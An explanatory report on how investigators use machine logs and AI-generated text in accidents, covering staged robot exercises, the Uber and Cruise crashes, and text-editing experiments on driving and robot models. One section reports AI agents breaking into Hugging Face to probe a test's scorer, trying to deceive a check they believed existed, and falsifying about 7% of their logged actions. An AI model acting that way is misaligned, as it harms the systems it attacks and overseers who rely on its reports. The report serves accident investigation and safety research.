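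The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone and then read the log. They treated the case as two accidents. The log was some evidence that Paul hadn't pushed Mike in the scuffle, because it showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time. But a fault on the day had kept the muscle readings out of the log, so the investigators had low confidence in that conclusion. The recorder measured movement only at the elbows and only once a second, so even complete data could have missed a quick shove or one from the shoulder, and couldn't have shown whether Paul meant to push Mike.

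The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log went to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost all power. This agreed with Paul's account and undermined the manager's theory. A faulty recorder can also log zeros, but the paramedic's trouble with the stiff arm suggested that the exoskeleton itself had failed.

In the story, the power failed while Paul was lifting a box, and the investigators concluded this. In the laboratory, the organisers disconnected the power when he wasn't moving a box, so that nobody got hurt. The elbow readings just before the zeros might therefore have come from an arm with no load. If so, a closer reading of the log could have led the investigators away from the intended answer. The findings also don't explain why the power failed, which a real inquiry would have to establish.

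To prevent similar accidents, the investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that staff must obey a manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor. They also recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton freezing under load when it loses power, and an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail, as they did in the only unplanned fault.

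Afterwards the investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews, because they could then have asked more specific questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive but incomplete. They had found the data hard to interpret and wanted software that could plot trends or play back the robot's movements, as well as an exoskeleton expert on the team. Subtask text would be much easier to read than columns of torque values, but this could increase the risk of being misled by an incomplete log, because investigators might form a theory from the text and then look for numbers to support it.

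### What the log contributed

The exercises show that a small team can use a log and interviews to reach a plausible account within a day, though a real investigation would take weeks or months. They also revealed practical needs, such as better display software, that the researchers might otherwise have missed. They don't show how much the log improved the result, because no team investigated the same accident without one. In the exoskeleton case, Paul's statement and the stiff arm might have been enough to suggest a power failure even without the log.

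Because the organisers knew the cause, they could check the investigators' conclusion, which is rarely possible after a real accident. But they also chose the cause, a complete loss of power, which is about the easiest fault to see in a log. Winfield wrote that the investigators had deduced what happened "with reasonable accuracy", but the published account has no scoring scheme to define this. Some participants were also insiders. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework, and a co-author of the exoskeleton study played the manufacturer's expert.

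In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues expected a robot's logs to differ even between formally identical scenarios, because its actions depend on what the people around it do. The project would therefore have needed many runs to estimate how often investigators get the cause of an accident wrong.

None of the published accounts of the staged accidents describes a robot that used a learned policy or generated its own text. Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, and the exoskeleton's recorded decisions were signals to switch on its elbow motors. The project had planned to add software that would let a robot explain its actions in plain language, but the accounts don't mention anyone using it.

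The same method could test whether subtask text helps investigators. The organisers could stage an accident in which a care robot writes "pick up the paracetamol bottle" and then takes the ibuprofen because of a fault they introduced in its executor. Some teams would receive the full log and others the same log without the text. If the teams with the text found the fault more often, that would be evidence for recording it. The organisers would also need to stage a case in which the text is wrong but has no effect on the motion, to see how often it leads investigators to blame the planner.

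## Real accidents investigated from machine logs

Investigators of real accidents have had much richer logs than investigators of staged ones. After two self-driving car crashes, they could read the labels the cars' software had given objects and events before it moved the car. After a break-in by software agents, they could read the agents' reasoning in plain language. The labels were stronger evidence of cause than the agents' reasoning, because the cars' software used them directly.

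### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo testing Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). By law the agency looks for causes and does not assign blame.

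Uber gave the investigators the data that its software had recorded during the trip, along with a playback of the sensor readings. From these they built a timeline, which is condensed here:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
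| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking held back |
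| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The labels explain why the car tracked the woman for more than four seconds without reacting to her. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle the goal of driving along its lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road, and until the last 1.5 seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

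By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car still could not avoid the crash within the braking limit. The software then sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

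A recorder that stored the label only every two seconds would have missed most of these changes, so its record would not have shown why the software kept losing track of her movement.

The recorded plan also showed that the car, which had begun to slow before the software recognised the emergency, was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. Speed data alone could not have distinguished this from a weak early reaction to the woman.

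Images alone would have been misleading too. The woman becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour on later nights found visibility considerably better than in the video.

### What the Tempe log could and couldn't establish

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from software that could neither classify the woman correctly nor predict her path. It also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it.

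The evidence against the operator came from other records. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving software, but its log contained no interaction by her in the last 19 minutes of the trip. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. With only a record of the software's decisions, investigators could have explained why the car didn't brake but missed the operator's distraction, which the NTSB considered the main cause.

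Investigators could check only part of Uber's data against an independent source. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had also recorded the car's movements, and the two sets of data agreed. But those modules had no record of object labels, because Volvo's detection systems were off during the drive. The video showed that "vehicle" was the wrong label for a woman with a bicycle, but investigators could not use it to confirm that Uber's software had assigned that label at the recorded time.

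The timeline also does not show why the software chose the wrong labels, so the log is much better evidence of a label's effects than of its causes. One passage in the report attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for people crossing elsewhere. Another attributes it to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its standard emergency braking would have avoided hitting her in 17, though the model assumed ideal sensors. Uber tested a September 2018 version of its software on a simulation of the crash and reported that this version would have classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

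Neither simulation reran the original software with only the label changed. After the crash, Uber modified the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber's simulation doesn't separate the effects of the changes, so it doesn't show which would have been enough to save the woman.

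### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her and dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the root cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators.

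Exponent found that the software performed well until the impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the software accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi slowed slightly just before hitting her.

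The woman had fallen out of view of the taxi's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software then made the crucial error of classifying the frontal impact as a side collision. As a result, the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business reports that it moved forward at 7.7 mph to reach the kerb, with the woman underneath.

This recorded misjudgement helps explain a manoeuvre that would otherwise be puzzling. From the motion alone, an investigator might suspect that the software had not detected a collision or that the brakes had failed. The classification counts against the first theory, because the software had registered an impact and responded to it. It also provides a reason for the pullover, since moving out of traffic may be sensible after a side impact.

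Carrier Management (2024), which carried a Reuters report on the analysis, lists two errors besides the misclassification. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about the taxi's own position. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. If the software had located it correctly, there might have been little reason to move it, even with the collision misclassified. An investigator who stopped at the misclassification would have had a correct but incomplete explanation.

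The evidence is weaker than in Tempe because the company under investigation paid for the analysis and published it with redactions, so outsiders have to take some of Exponent's reasoning on trust. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, is also concerned that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors and that its report does not describe General Motors' internal discussions. Still, Koopman (2024) judged that the two reports contain enough information to reconstruct the sequence of events.

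### Why a module's label differs from generated text

In both cars, the recorded label was the value that the next part of the software used. The software was modular, with separate parts that passed defined values to one another. When Uber's perception software produced the label "bicycle", the path predictor used it to assign a goal. When Cruise's software classified the impact as a side collision, that classification determined the response. Because the label's effect was part of the design, investigators could establish it from a description of the software.

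"Bicycle" was a poor description of the woman and "side collision" was false, but both labels were good evidence because the software acted on them. With a well-documented modular system, an investigator can use a false label to trace how an error in perception led to an error in motion.

Information other than the labels also influenced the car's motion. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software labelled the woman "other" and predicted that she would stay still, yet it planned to steer around her because she was now partly in the car's lane. The NTSB also warns that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its timeline. So the Uber car, too, had a path from sensors to motion that bypassed the label. In the Uber car, though, engineers could say what information travelled along that path and how the software combined it with the label.

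Suppose a learned driving model had been in control in Tempe and had written, 2.5 seconds before impact, "a cyclist is moving along the left lane, so continue". That text would have contained almost the same information as the logged label and prediction. But it wouldn't have shown why the car continued, because the model could have produced the same trajectory directly from the camera input, without using the text.

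Subtask text sent to a separate executor is closer to Uber's label, but the executor's training determines how much weight the text has relative to the camera image. Uber's software also had only four labels for detected objects, each with a documented effect on the prediction. A robot can generate too many different sentences for anyone to document the effect of each one.

### Reading software agents' reasoning for motive

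In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own report in August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

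The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Each contained an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. This text is close to a learned robot's reasoning trace, although these agents had no bodies. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

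To infer motive, they took 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined, and had other AI agents tag the reasons in each one's text. An agent could have several tags. The taggers marked 97 as interested in the program that scored the test, or in information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. They marked 25 as having an assignment from a fellow agent and 21 as wanting to help the group. When each agent was assigned a single main motive, about 60% were classed as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or records.

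Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in how the scorer worked, rather than by a wish to steal answers. This caution is justified, because they had no time to inspect the tags in detail and found the two leading motives hard to separate, since an agent might look for old records to learn about the scorer. The text also often lacked a clear explanation of how the break-in would help.

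The agents' reasoning did explain one thing that their actions alone could hardly have explained. They had found a way to produce answers that would have passed the test, but they spent days on elaborate alternatives. Their text shows that they did this because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, but the agents' long efforts to deceive it fit their belief that it existed. The text was valuable because it revealed this mistaken belief, much as a cockpit recording can reveal that a crew misunderstood their situation.

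The text was also evidence against the theory that the agents had misunderstood their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no agent that concluded the break-in was part of the assignment. But recognising this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, while others expressed doubts and carried on.

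### How far the investigators could trust the text

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so people couldn't read them all. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make that agent's conduct look more innocent than it was.

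Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created an unusual conflict of interest, because the model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. They were less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could analyse by hand. A robot that writes two short texts a second would produce far less to read, but months of logs from a whole fleet might also be too much for people to analyse by hand.

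Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, logging a command or result that differed from what had really happened. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In some cases the agent described the deception in its reasoning, which made the reasoning more reliable than the action log. The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at it. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might write something different.

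The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and partly reconstructed the order of events, even though they had the full chain of thought. They tested their method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI was able to retrieve.

The investigators couldn't tell from the text whether the stated reasons had produced the actions, and they couldn't test this by rerunning most of the agents with altered reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the attackers, so the investigators had no access to it. Investigators of a robot accident could face the same problem if the manufacturer withdrew the model for safety reasons and refused to let them run it in isolation.

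The text also could not prove that a motive was absent. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people rather than by automated checks. That is some evidence against such a motive, but a model can act on a tendency it never puts into words, and the searches may have missed a few serious cases.

It was also unclear why the agents behaved this way. An OpenAI researcher suggested that they had joined in because their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, but this was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry that METR wants, which would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would need records that are not in the agents' transcripts.

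### Humanoid robot incidents

No published investigation of a humanoid robot incident from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used text generated by a robot's learned model. The public evidence about these incidents is mostly videos, company statements and legal claims.

In February 2025, a widely shared video showed a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree lurching towards spectators at a festival. The organisers reportedly called it a robot failure, which doesn't distinguish a sensor fault from a control error or an operator's mistake. In November 2025, a former safety engineer at the American manufacturer Figure alleged in a lawsuit that one of its robots had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his claims. No public investigation report seems to have established a technical cause in either case, and it isn't publicly known whether either robot was generating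 subtask text or a reasoning trace at the time.

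## Experiments that change the text and watch the robot

The log of a single run can't show whether the robot's motion depended on its text. Researchers who have the model can test this by keeping the camera image and the instruction fixed, replacing the text, and comparing the new motion with the original motion.

Such a test needs controls. Inserting text into a model may disturb the motion, so careful researchers also reinsert the model's own words and check that the motion stays the same. A model may also react to any change of wording, so they compare an edit that reverses the meaning with a paraphrase or gibberish. The motion must also change in the way the new text describes to show that the robot follows it, since an edit can affect the motion in other ways.

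Even a well-controlled edit shows how text can affect a robot, but the original text may not have had that effect. For example, replacing "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen" in the trace might send the gripper to the ibuprofen, even if the original word added nothing to the nurse's instruction, which already named the paracetamol. The experiments described here also ran in simulators or on recorded drives, so nobody knows whether the effects would be as large on a physical robot.

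Researchers first studied this question in language models that only answer in text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, credit Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg with distinguishing faithful explanations from merely plausible ones in 2020 and arguing that only an intervention can establish faithfulness. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues a model's reasoning never mentioned could shift its answers by up to 36%. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or added mistakes to it to see whether the answer changed. The robot studies use much the same method, but where a text answer either changes or doesn't, they can measure smaller effects, such as an arm moving a few millimetres towards the wrong bottle.

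### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh and colleagues ran their main test of DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tabletop tasks from a standard benchmark. The tasks all use the same scene and objects and differ only in the goal, such as turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on the rack. The robot can't tell the goal from the image, so it has to get it from the instruction or from its own reasoning trace.

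The researchers corrupted a text by replacing only the object names, each with another from a list of 29. They compared four conditions, with 600 episodes in each.

| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% | |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% | 20.8 points |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 points |
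| Object names swapped | Correct trace inserted | 59.3% | 38.0 points |

When the instruction was corrupted, inserting a correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. All ten tasks improved, but the gain was 86.7 points for turning on the stove and only 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack. Because the inserted trace was the only text that named the right goal, the robot's motion must have depended on it.

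Before the run, the researchers predicted in writing that a correct trace would leave a shortfall of 5 to 15 points. It left 38.0 points, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Some of the shortfall may come from the wrong instruction's influence on the motion, and some from the difficulty of working with two conflicting texts.

The method of inserting text may also have contributed to the 47.8-point gain, because it duplicated the markers that open and close a trace. When the researchers reinserted the model's own trace in one state, the first action changed by at most 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest component of the arm's movement. That difference isn't trivial, and they didn't measure its effect on success. The duplicate markers could have changed the size of the gain, but they can't explain the gain itself, since they contain no information about the goal.

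When only the trace was wrong, success fell by 20.8 points, so the robot still achieved the commanded goal in about three-quarters of episodes. When only the instruction was wrong, it achieved the goal named in the trace in 59.3% of episodes. This comparison is weak evidence that the instruction outweighs the trace. Trinh and colleagues did not test the difference for significance, and ten tasks were too few for a reliable test. The replacement names also changed from episode to episode in one condition but stayed the same throughout a run of each task in the other.

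Many of the replacement names also referred to objects that weren't in the scene. The robot can't pick up an absent object, so it may follow whichever text names one that is present. The researchers replayed and inspected five episodes of the stove task, and these fit this explanation. When the corrupted trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, all of them absent, the robot still turned on the stove. When it named the cream cheese, which was present, the robot went for the cream cheese both times. In one of these episodes, the trace described a knob on the cream cheese and ended with an instruction to turn it, and the robot never touched the stove.

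A mix-up between two medicine bottles on the same shelf resembles the cream cheese episodes, because both names refer to something within reach. A wrong name may therefore steer the robot more strongly in such a case than the average loss of 20.8 points suggests, but the cream cheese evidence is only two episodes of one task. Trinh and colleagues scored only whether the robot achieved the commanded goal, so their totals don't show how many failures came from pursuing the wrong object rather than from fumbling.

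### Other ways of corrupting the trace

The same group had earlier tested seven kinds of text corruption on 40 tasks, keeping the instruction correct. Swapping object names reduced success the most, by 8.3 points overall. Success fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but by only 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on the other three sets of tasks, where the scene or the fixed form of the task reveals more of the goal. In the set of long tasks, for example, eight of the nine scenes have only one task each, so a robot that recognises the scene hardly needs any text.

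Most of the other corruptions changed overall success by less than four points. These included shuffling the sentences, reversing direction words such as "left" and "right" or "open" and "close", and replacing half the trace with random tokens. Filler text also had little effect, but the two versions of the paper describe this test differently. In one, the filler replaces the whole trace, and in the other it is only added to the trace, which would be a much weaker test.

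In another condition, a 70-billion-parameter language model rewrote each trace as a plausible but wrong plan. The score fell by only half a point. The group suggested that a plausible rewrite keeps most of the references to objects that the robot needs. They may be right, but they had instructed the language model to name wrong targets, so the explanation depends on how often it did so.

Replacing the trace with random text best shows how much the robot needs it. When all of the trace was random tokens, DeepThinkVLA's success on LIBERO-Goal fell by 16.5 points, only slightly less than the 19.3 points for swapped names. Much of the harm from a wrong name could therefore come from losing the right one. DeepThinkVLA still completed most of the tasks with a meaningless trace, presumably by relying on the instruction.

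As a check, the group inserted the same corrupted text into OpenVLA-OFT, a model that doesn't generate a trace, and found no effect on its success. Trinh and colleagues cite another robot model, CoTinyVLA, that depends on its own text as DeepThinkVLA does. Its success rate falls when researchers corrupt or empty the plan it writes at the start of an episode.

### Correcting and inverting single statements

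A Stanford group got a less encouraging result from the same model, DeepThinkVLA, in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. It trained a separate network to predict, while the model was still writing its trace, whether the finished trace would be correct. When the network predicted that a correct trace was unlikely, it steered the choice of the next words. The language model Claude Opus 5 then judged the traces against the camera images.

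The accuracy of the original traces depended heavily on the kind of statement. The judge accepted 94.4% of statements about which object was which and 82.2% of statements about position, but only 69.3% of statements about whether the gripper was holding something and 68.8% of statements about what to do next. Steering raised accuracy to 90.2% for the grasp statements and 85.9% for the action statements, while accuracy for the other two kinds stayed about the same.

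Steering did not improve the robot's success rate, which was 78.9% without steering and 78.3% with it over 1,509 simulated episodes. The text did affect some episodes, because the outcome changed in 145 of them. Of these, 68 changed from failure to success and 77 from success to failure, which is roughly what random disturbance would produce.

The researchers also checked whether the gripper moved as the trace described. About 81% of traces contained an intention to grasp or release. During the next ten actions, the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the described direction in 9.0% of these cases, moved more than 2 mm in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and stayed within 2 mm in the rest. The match was worst for intentions to release, after which the gripper opened in 8.7% of cases and closed in 23.7%. With steering, movement in the described direction rose to 14.0% overall, and movement in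 the opposite direction fell to 10.4%.

The large share of cases without movement doesn't necessarily mean that the text was wrong. A robot still approaching a mug may write "grasp the mug" several times before its fingers need to close, and ten actions may be too short a window to capture the grasp. The cases in which the robot announced a release and then closed its gripper are stronger evidence of a mismatch. An investigator who took "release the bottle" as evidence that the robot let go at that moment would be wrong far more often than right.

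To test dependence directly, the Stanford group ran the same 100 episodes with different texts in place of the model's own trace. Some edits inverted only one kind of statement, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is not now holding" or "grasp" to "release".

| Text given to the model | Task success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 86% | |
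| Correct trace | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity inverted | 87% | 25.8% |
| Positions inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action choice inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No trace | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in task success was statistically significant. If the robot followed its text, inverting the stated action should have been the most harmful edit, but it changed the gripper command in only 18.8% of action chunks, fewer than gibberish did. None of the edits measurably changed how far the gripper moved towards the target. The group concluded that the text affects the robot's actions, but not in the direction its meaning would suggest.

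The percentages in the last column need some caution because they compare each edited run with the original run. Once two runs have diverged, later commands can differ just because the arm is somewhere else. The study also had no paraphrase condition, so the table doesn't show how much disagreement a harmless rewording would have caused. These problems make it hard to rank the edits, but the results still count against the claim that the robot carried out its stated actions.

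### How the two results fit together

The two studies had similar results for most kinds of statement. In both, reversing words for position or direction had little effect on success. Their results for object names appear to conflict, since swapping the names lowered success by 20.8 points in Trinh and colleagues' study but did not lower it in the Stanford group's.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The loss of 20.8 points was measured on scenes chosen because the image leaves the goal open. Over all 40 tasks the loss was 8.3 points, and an experiment with 100 episodes can easily miss an effect of that size. The Stanford group estimated that most of its edits could have an effect of up to about ten points in either direction. Its interval for object names was somewhat narrower, from a loss of five points to a gain of seven, so sample size may not fully explain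 the difference.

The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name throughout the trace. The Stanford group inverted statements about an object's identity but left the rest of the trace unchanged, so the correct name could have remained in another sentence. The Stanford group also used tasks from a harder version of the benchmark, with altered lighting and textures, and distracting objects.

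The instruction stayed correct throughout the Stanford substitutions, which may be why the robot did well without any trace. When Trinh and colleagues took away the correct instruction, the trace made a large difference. DeepThinkVLA most likely uses the object names in its trace to select a target, especially when the instruction and the image don't make the target clear. How it then moves, and when it closes the gripper, seems to depend mostly on the camera. No experiment has tested this explanation by making both kinds of edit on the same set of tasks.

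### Reading a log sentence by sentence

If this reading is right, an investigator should assess each statement in a trace separately. Suppose a care robot running this model delivered ibuprofen, and its last trace read: "The paracetamol bottle is on the left. The gripper is holding the bottle. Release it on the tray."

The word "paracetamol" deserves the most attention because DeepThinkVLA usually names objects correctly, and changing the name can change the target. If the trace had named ibuprofen, the investigator would have good reason to suspect that the error arose before the motion, and could test this by correcting the name and running the model again. The trace names the right drug, which suggests that the error arose in producing the motion, but this evidence is weaker because the robot can also act against its trace.

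"On the left" is much weaker evidence. If the bottle was on the right, the model described the scene incorrectly, but the mistake may have had no effect on where the arm went. The investigator should check the statement about the gripper against the finger readings, since nearly a third of such statements were wrong in the simulated tests. "Release it" is a poor predictor of what the gripper did next.

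These weights apply to one model on simulated tabletops. A robot with another model might respond to direction words but not to object names. Investigators would need results from similar edits on the model version that was running during the incident, and a manufacturer could produce them before selling the robot. Average results still wouldn't show whether a particular sentence caused an accident. Investigators would have to replay the incident to find out.

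### Driving models respond differently

The Stanford group's steering method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a version of the driving model whose text Foutter and colleagues examined. It raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers defined the difficult drives as those on which the unsteered car strayed far from the recorded route, so a second run without steering might also have shown some improvement.

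In one test, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text was about the green light for traffic going straight on. The researchers replaced this with text saying that the car should stop for the arrow, and the planned path then slowed towards a stop. In this single example, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres, using the closest of six sampled paths each time.

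The evidence on braking is harder to interpret. On the difficult drives, steering increased the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after these statements went from -8.4 to -24.0 metres per second. The group took this as evidence that the car acts on its statements. But if those totals are sums over all the statements, the average drop per statement was only about 0.003 metres per second before steering and 0.004 after it. An investigator would want to know what share of the braking statements the car carried out, but the paper doesn't give that figure.

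Nguyen and colleagues at Uber provide stronger evidence. They replaced the text of three driving models in a simulator. Reinserting each model's own text left its planned path essentially unchanged. When they continuously gave Alpamayo 1.5 the text "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" on an empty road, the car travelled about 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than with the model's own text. Text about a clear road lengthened the planned path slightly, so both changes matched the meaning of the inserted text.

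They then placed real obstacles in the simulated road and gave the model text stating that the road was clear. With its own text, the car stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

The same false sentence could therefore be a cause of one collision and irrelevant to another. An investigator would have to consider both the text about the obstacle and how clearly the camera showed it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened its vision and made the text more influential than it would be on a real road.

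ORION, another of the three models, gave the opposite result. Its text agreed with its motion more often than Alpamayo's did, but the text's meaning did not control the motion. When the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane and the need to stop, the car drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. One of ORION's own texts was a recommendation to keep the same speed, yet inserting it shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling all its words shortened the path by almost the same amount, and replacing them with the word "depicts", repeated, roughly doubled the shortening.

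The good agreement between text and motion in ORION's log could therefore mislead an investigator, since the model probably derived both from the same image. The text did affect the planned path, but through properties such as its length and the presence of certain words. Nobody could discover this effect by reading the text for its meaning.

Models with the same architecture can give different results depending on their training. Alpamayo R1, the earlier version, has the same architecture as Alpamayo 1.5, but the inserted text changed its planned path only a third to a fifth as much. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to further training meant to align text and action. DeepThinkVLA was also trained for this purpose, but with much less effect in the Stanford tests, so an investigator can't rely on a manufacturer's description of its training. A software update could also change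 how useful a logged sentence is as evidence, even if the wording stays the same.

### A paraphrase as the baseline

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models on recorded scenes, with a control for changes of wording. Let D be the average distance between corresponding points on two planned paths. For each scene, they calculated

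Δ = D(a_edited, a_own) − D(a_paraphrased, a_own)

where a_own is the path planned with the model's own text, a_edited the path planned with altered text, and a_paraphrased the path planned with a rewording that keeps the meaning. A positive Δ means that the edit moved the path more than a harmless rewording did. To provide a scale for each model, the researchers also blanked its cameras and measured how far the path moved.

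Of the four models, Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning. When the researchers replaced its stated decision with a different one, the path moved 0.64 metres more than with a paraphrase, and its endpoint moved 2.09 metres more. The path shift was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, so they describe the link between text and motion as weak. That comparison may be too severe for an investigator, because blanking the cameras is about the largest disturbance possible, and a two-metre shift can determine whether a car hits a cyclist.

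For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect on both ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA. This agrees with the simulator finding that ORION depends on having text of a certain form rather than on what the text means.

Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo 1.5's text announced a move to the left or right, the planned path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, despite its weak response to meaning. The endpoint may be an unfair test for Alpamayo, whose text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle. After nudging left, a car can return to its lane or follow a bend to the right. Still, an investigator shouldn't assume that Alpamayo's statements about steering are as reliable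 as the braking experiments might suggest.

The group also erased objects from the images and let the models write new text. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the path did not always follow it. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the planned path stayed about the same. Logged text can therefore reflect changes in the scene and still describe the motion poorly.

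### Transplanted reasoning in a language-model agent

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a language-model agent's choice of action forms as it writes its reasoning, which the robot experiments don't measure. In the study, the model gpt-oss-20b navigated a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it received a text map, wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

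The researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the reasoning's original decision an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they included. It gave the move from the map's original decision only 13% to 17%.

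When the researchers added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The reasoning text therefore had a strong causal effect on this agent's action, and the effect depended on what the text said.

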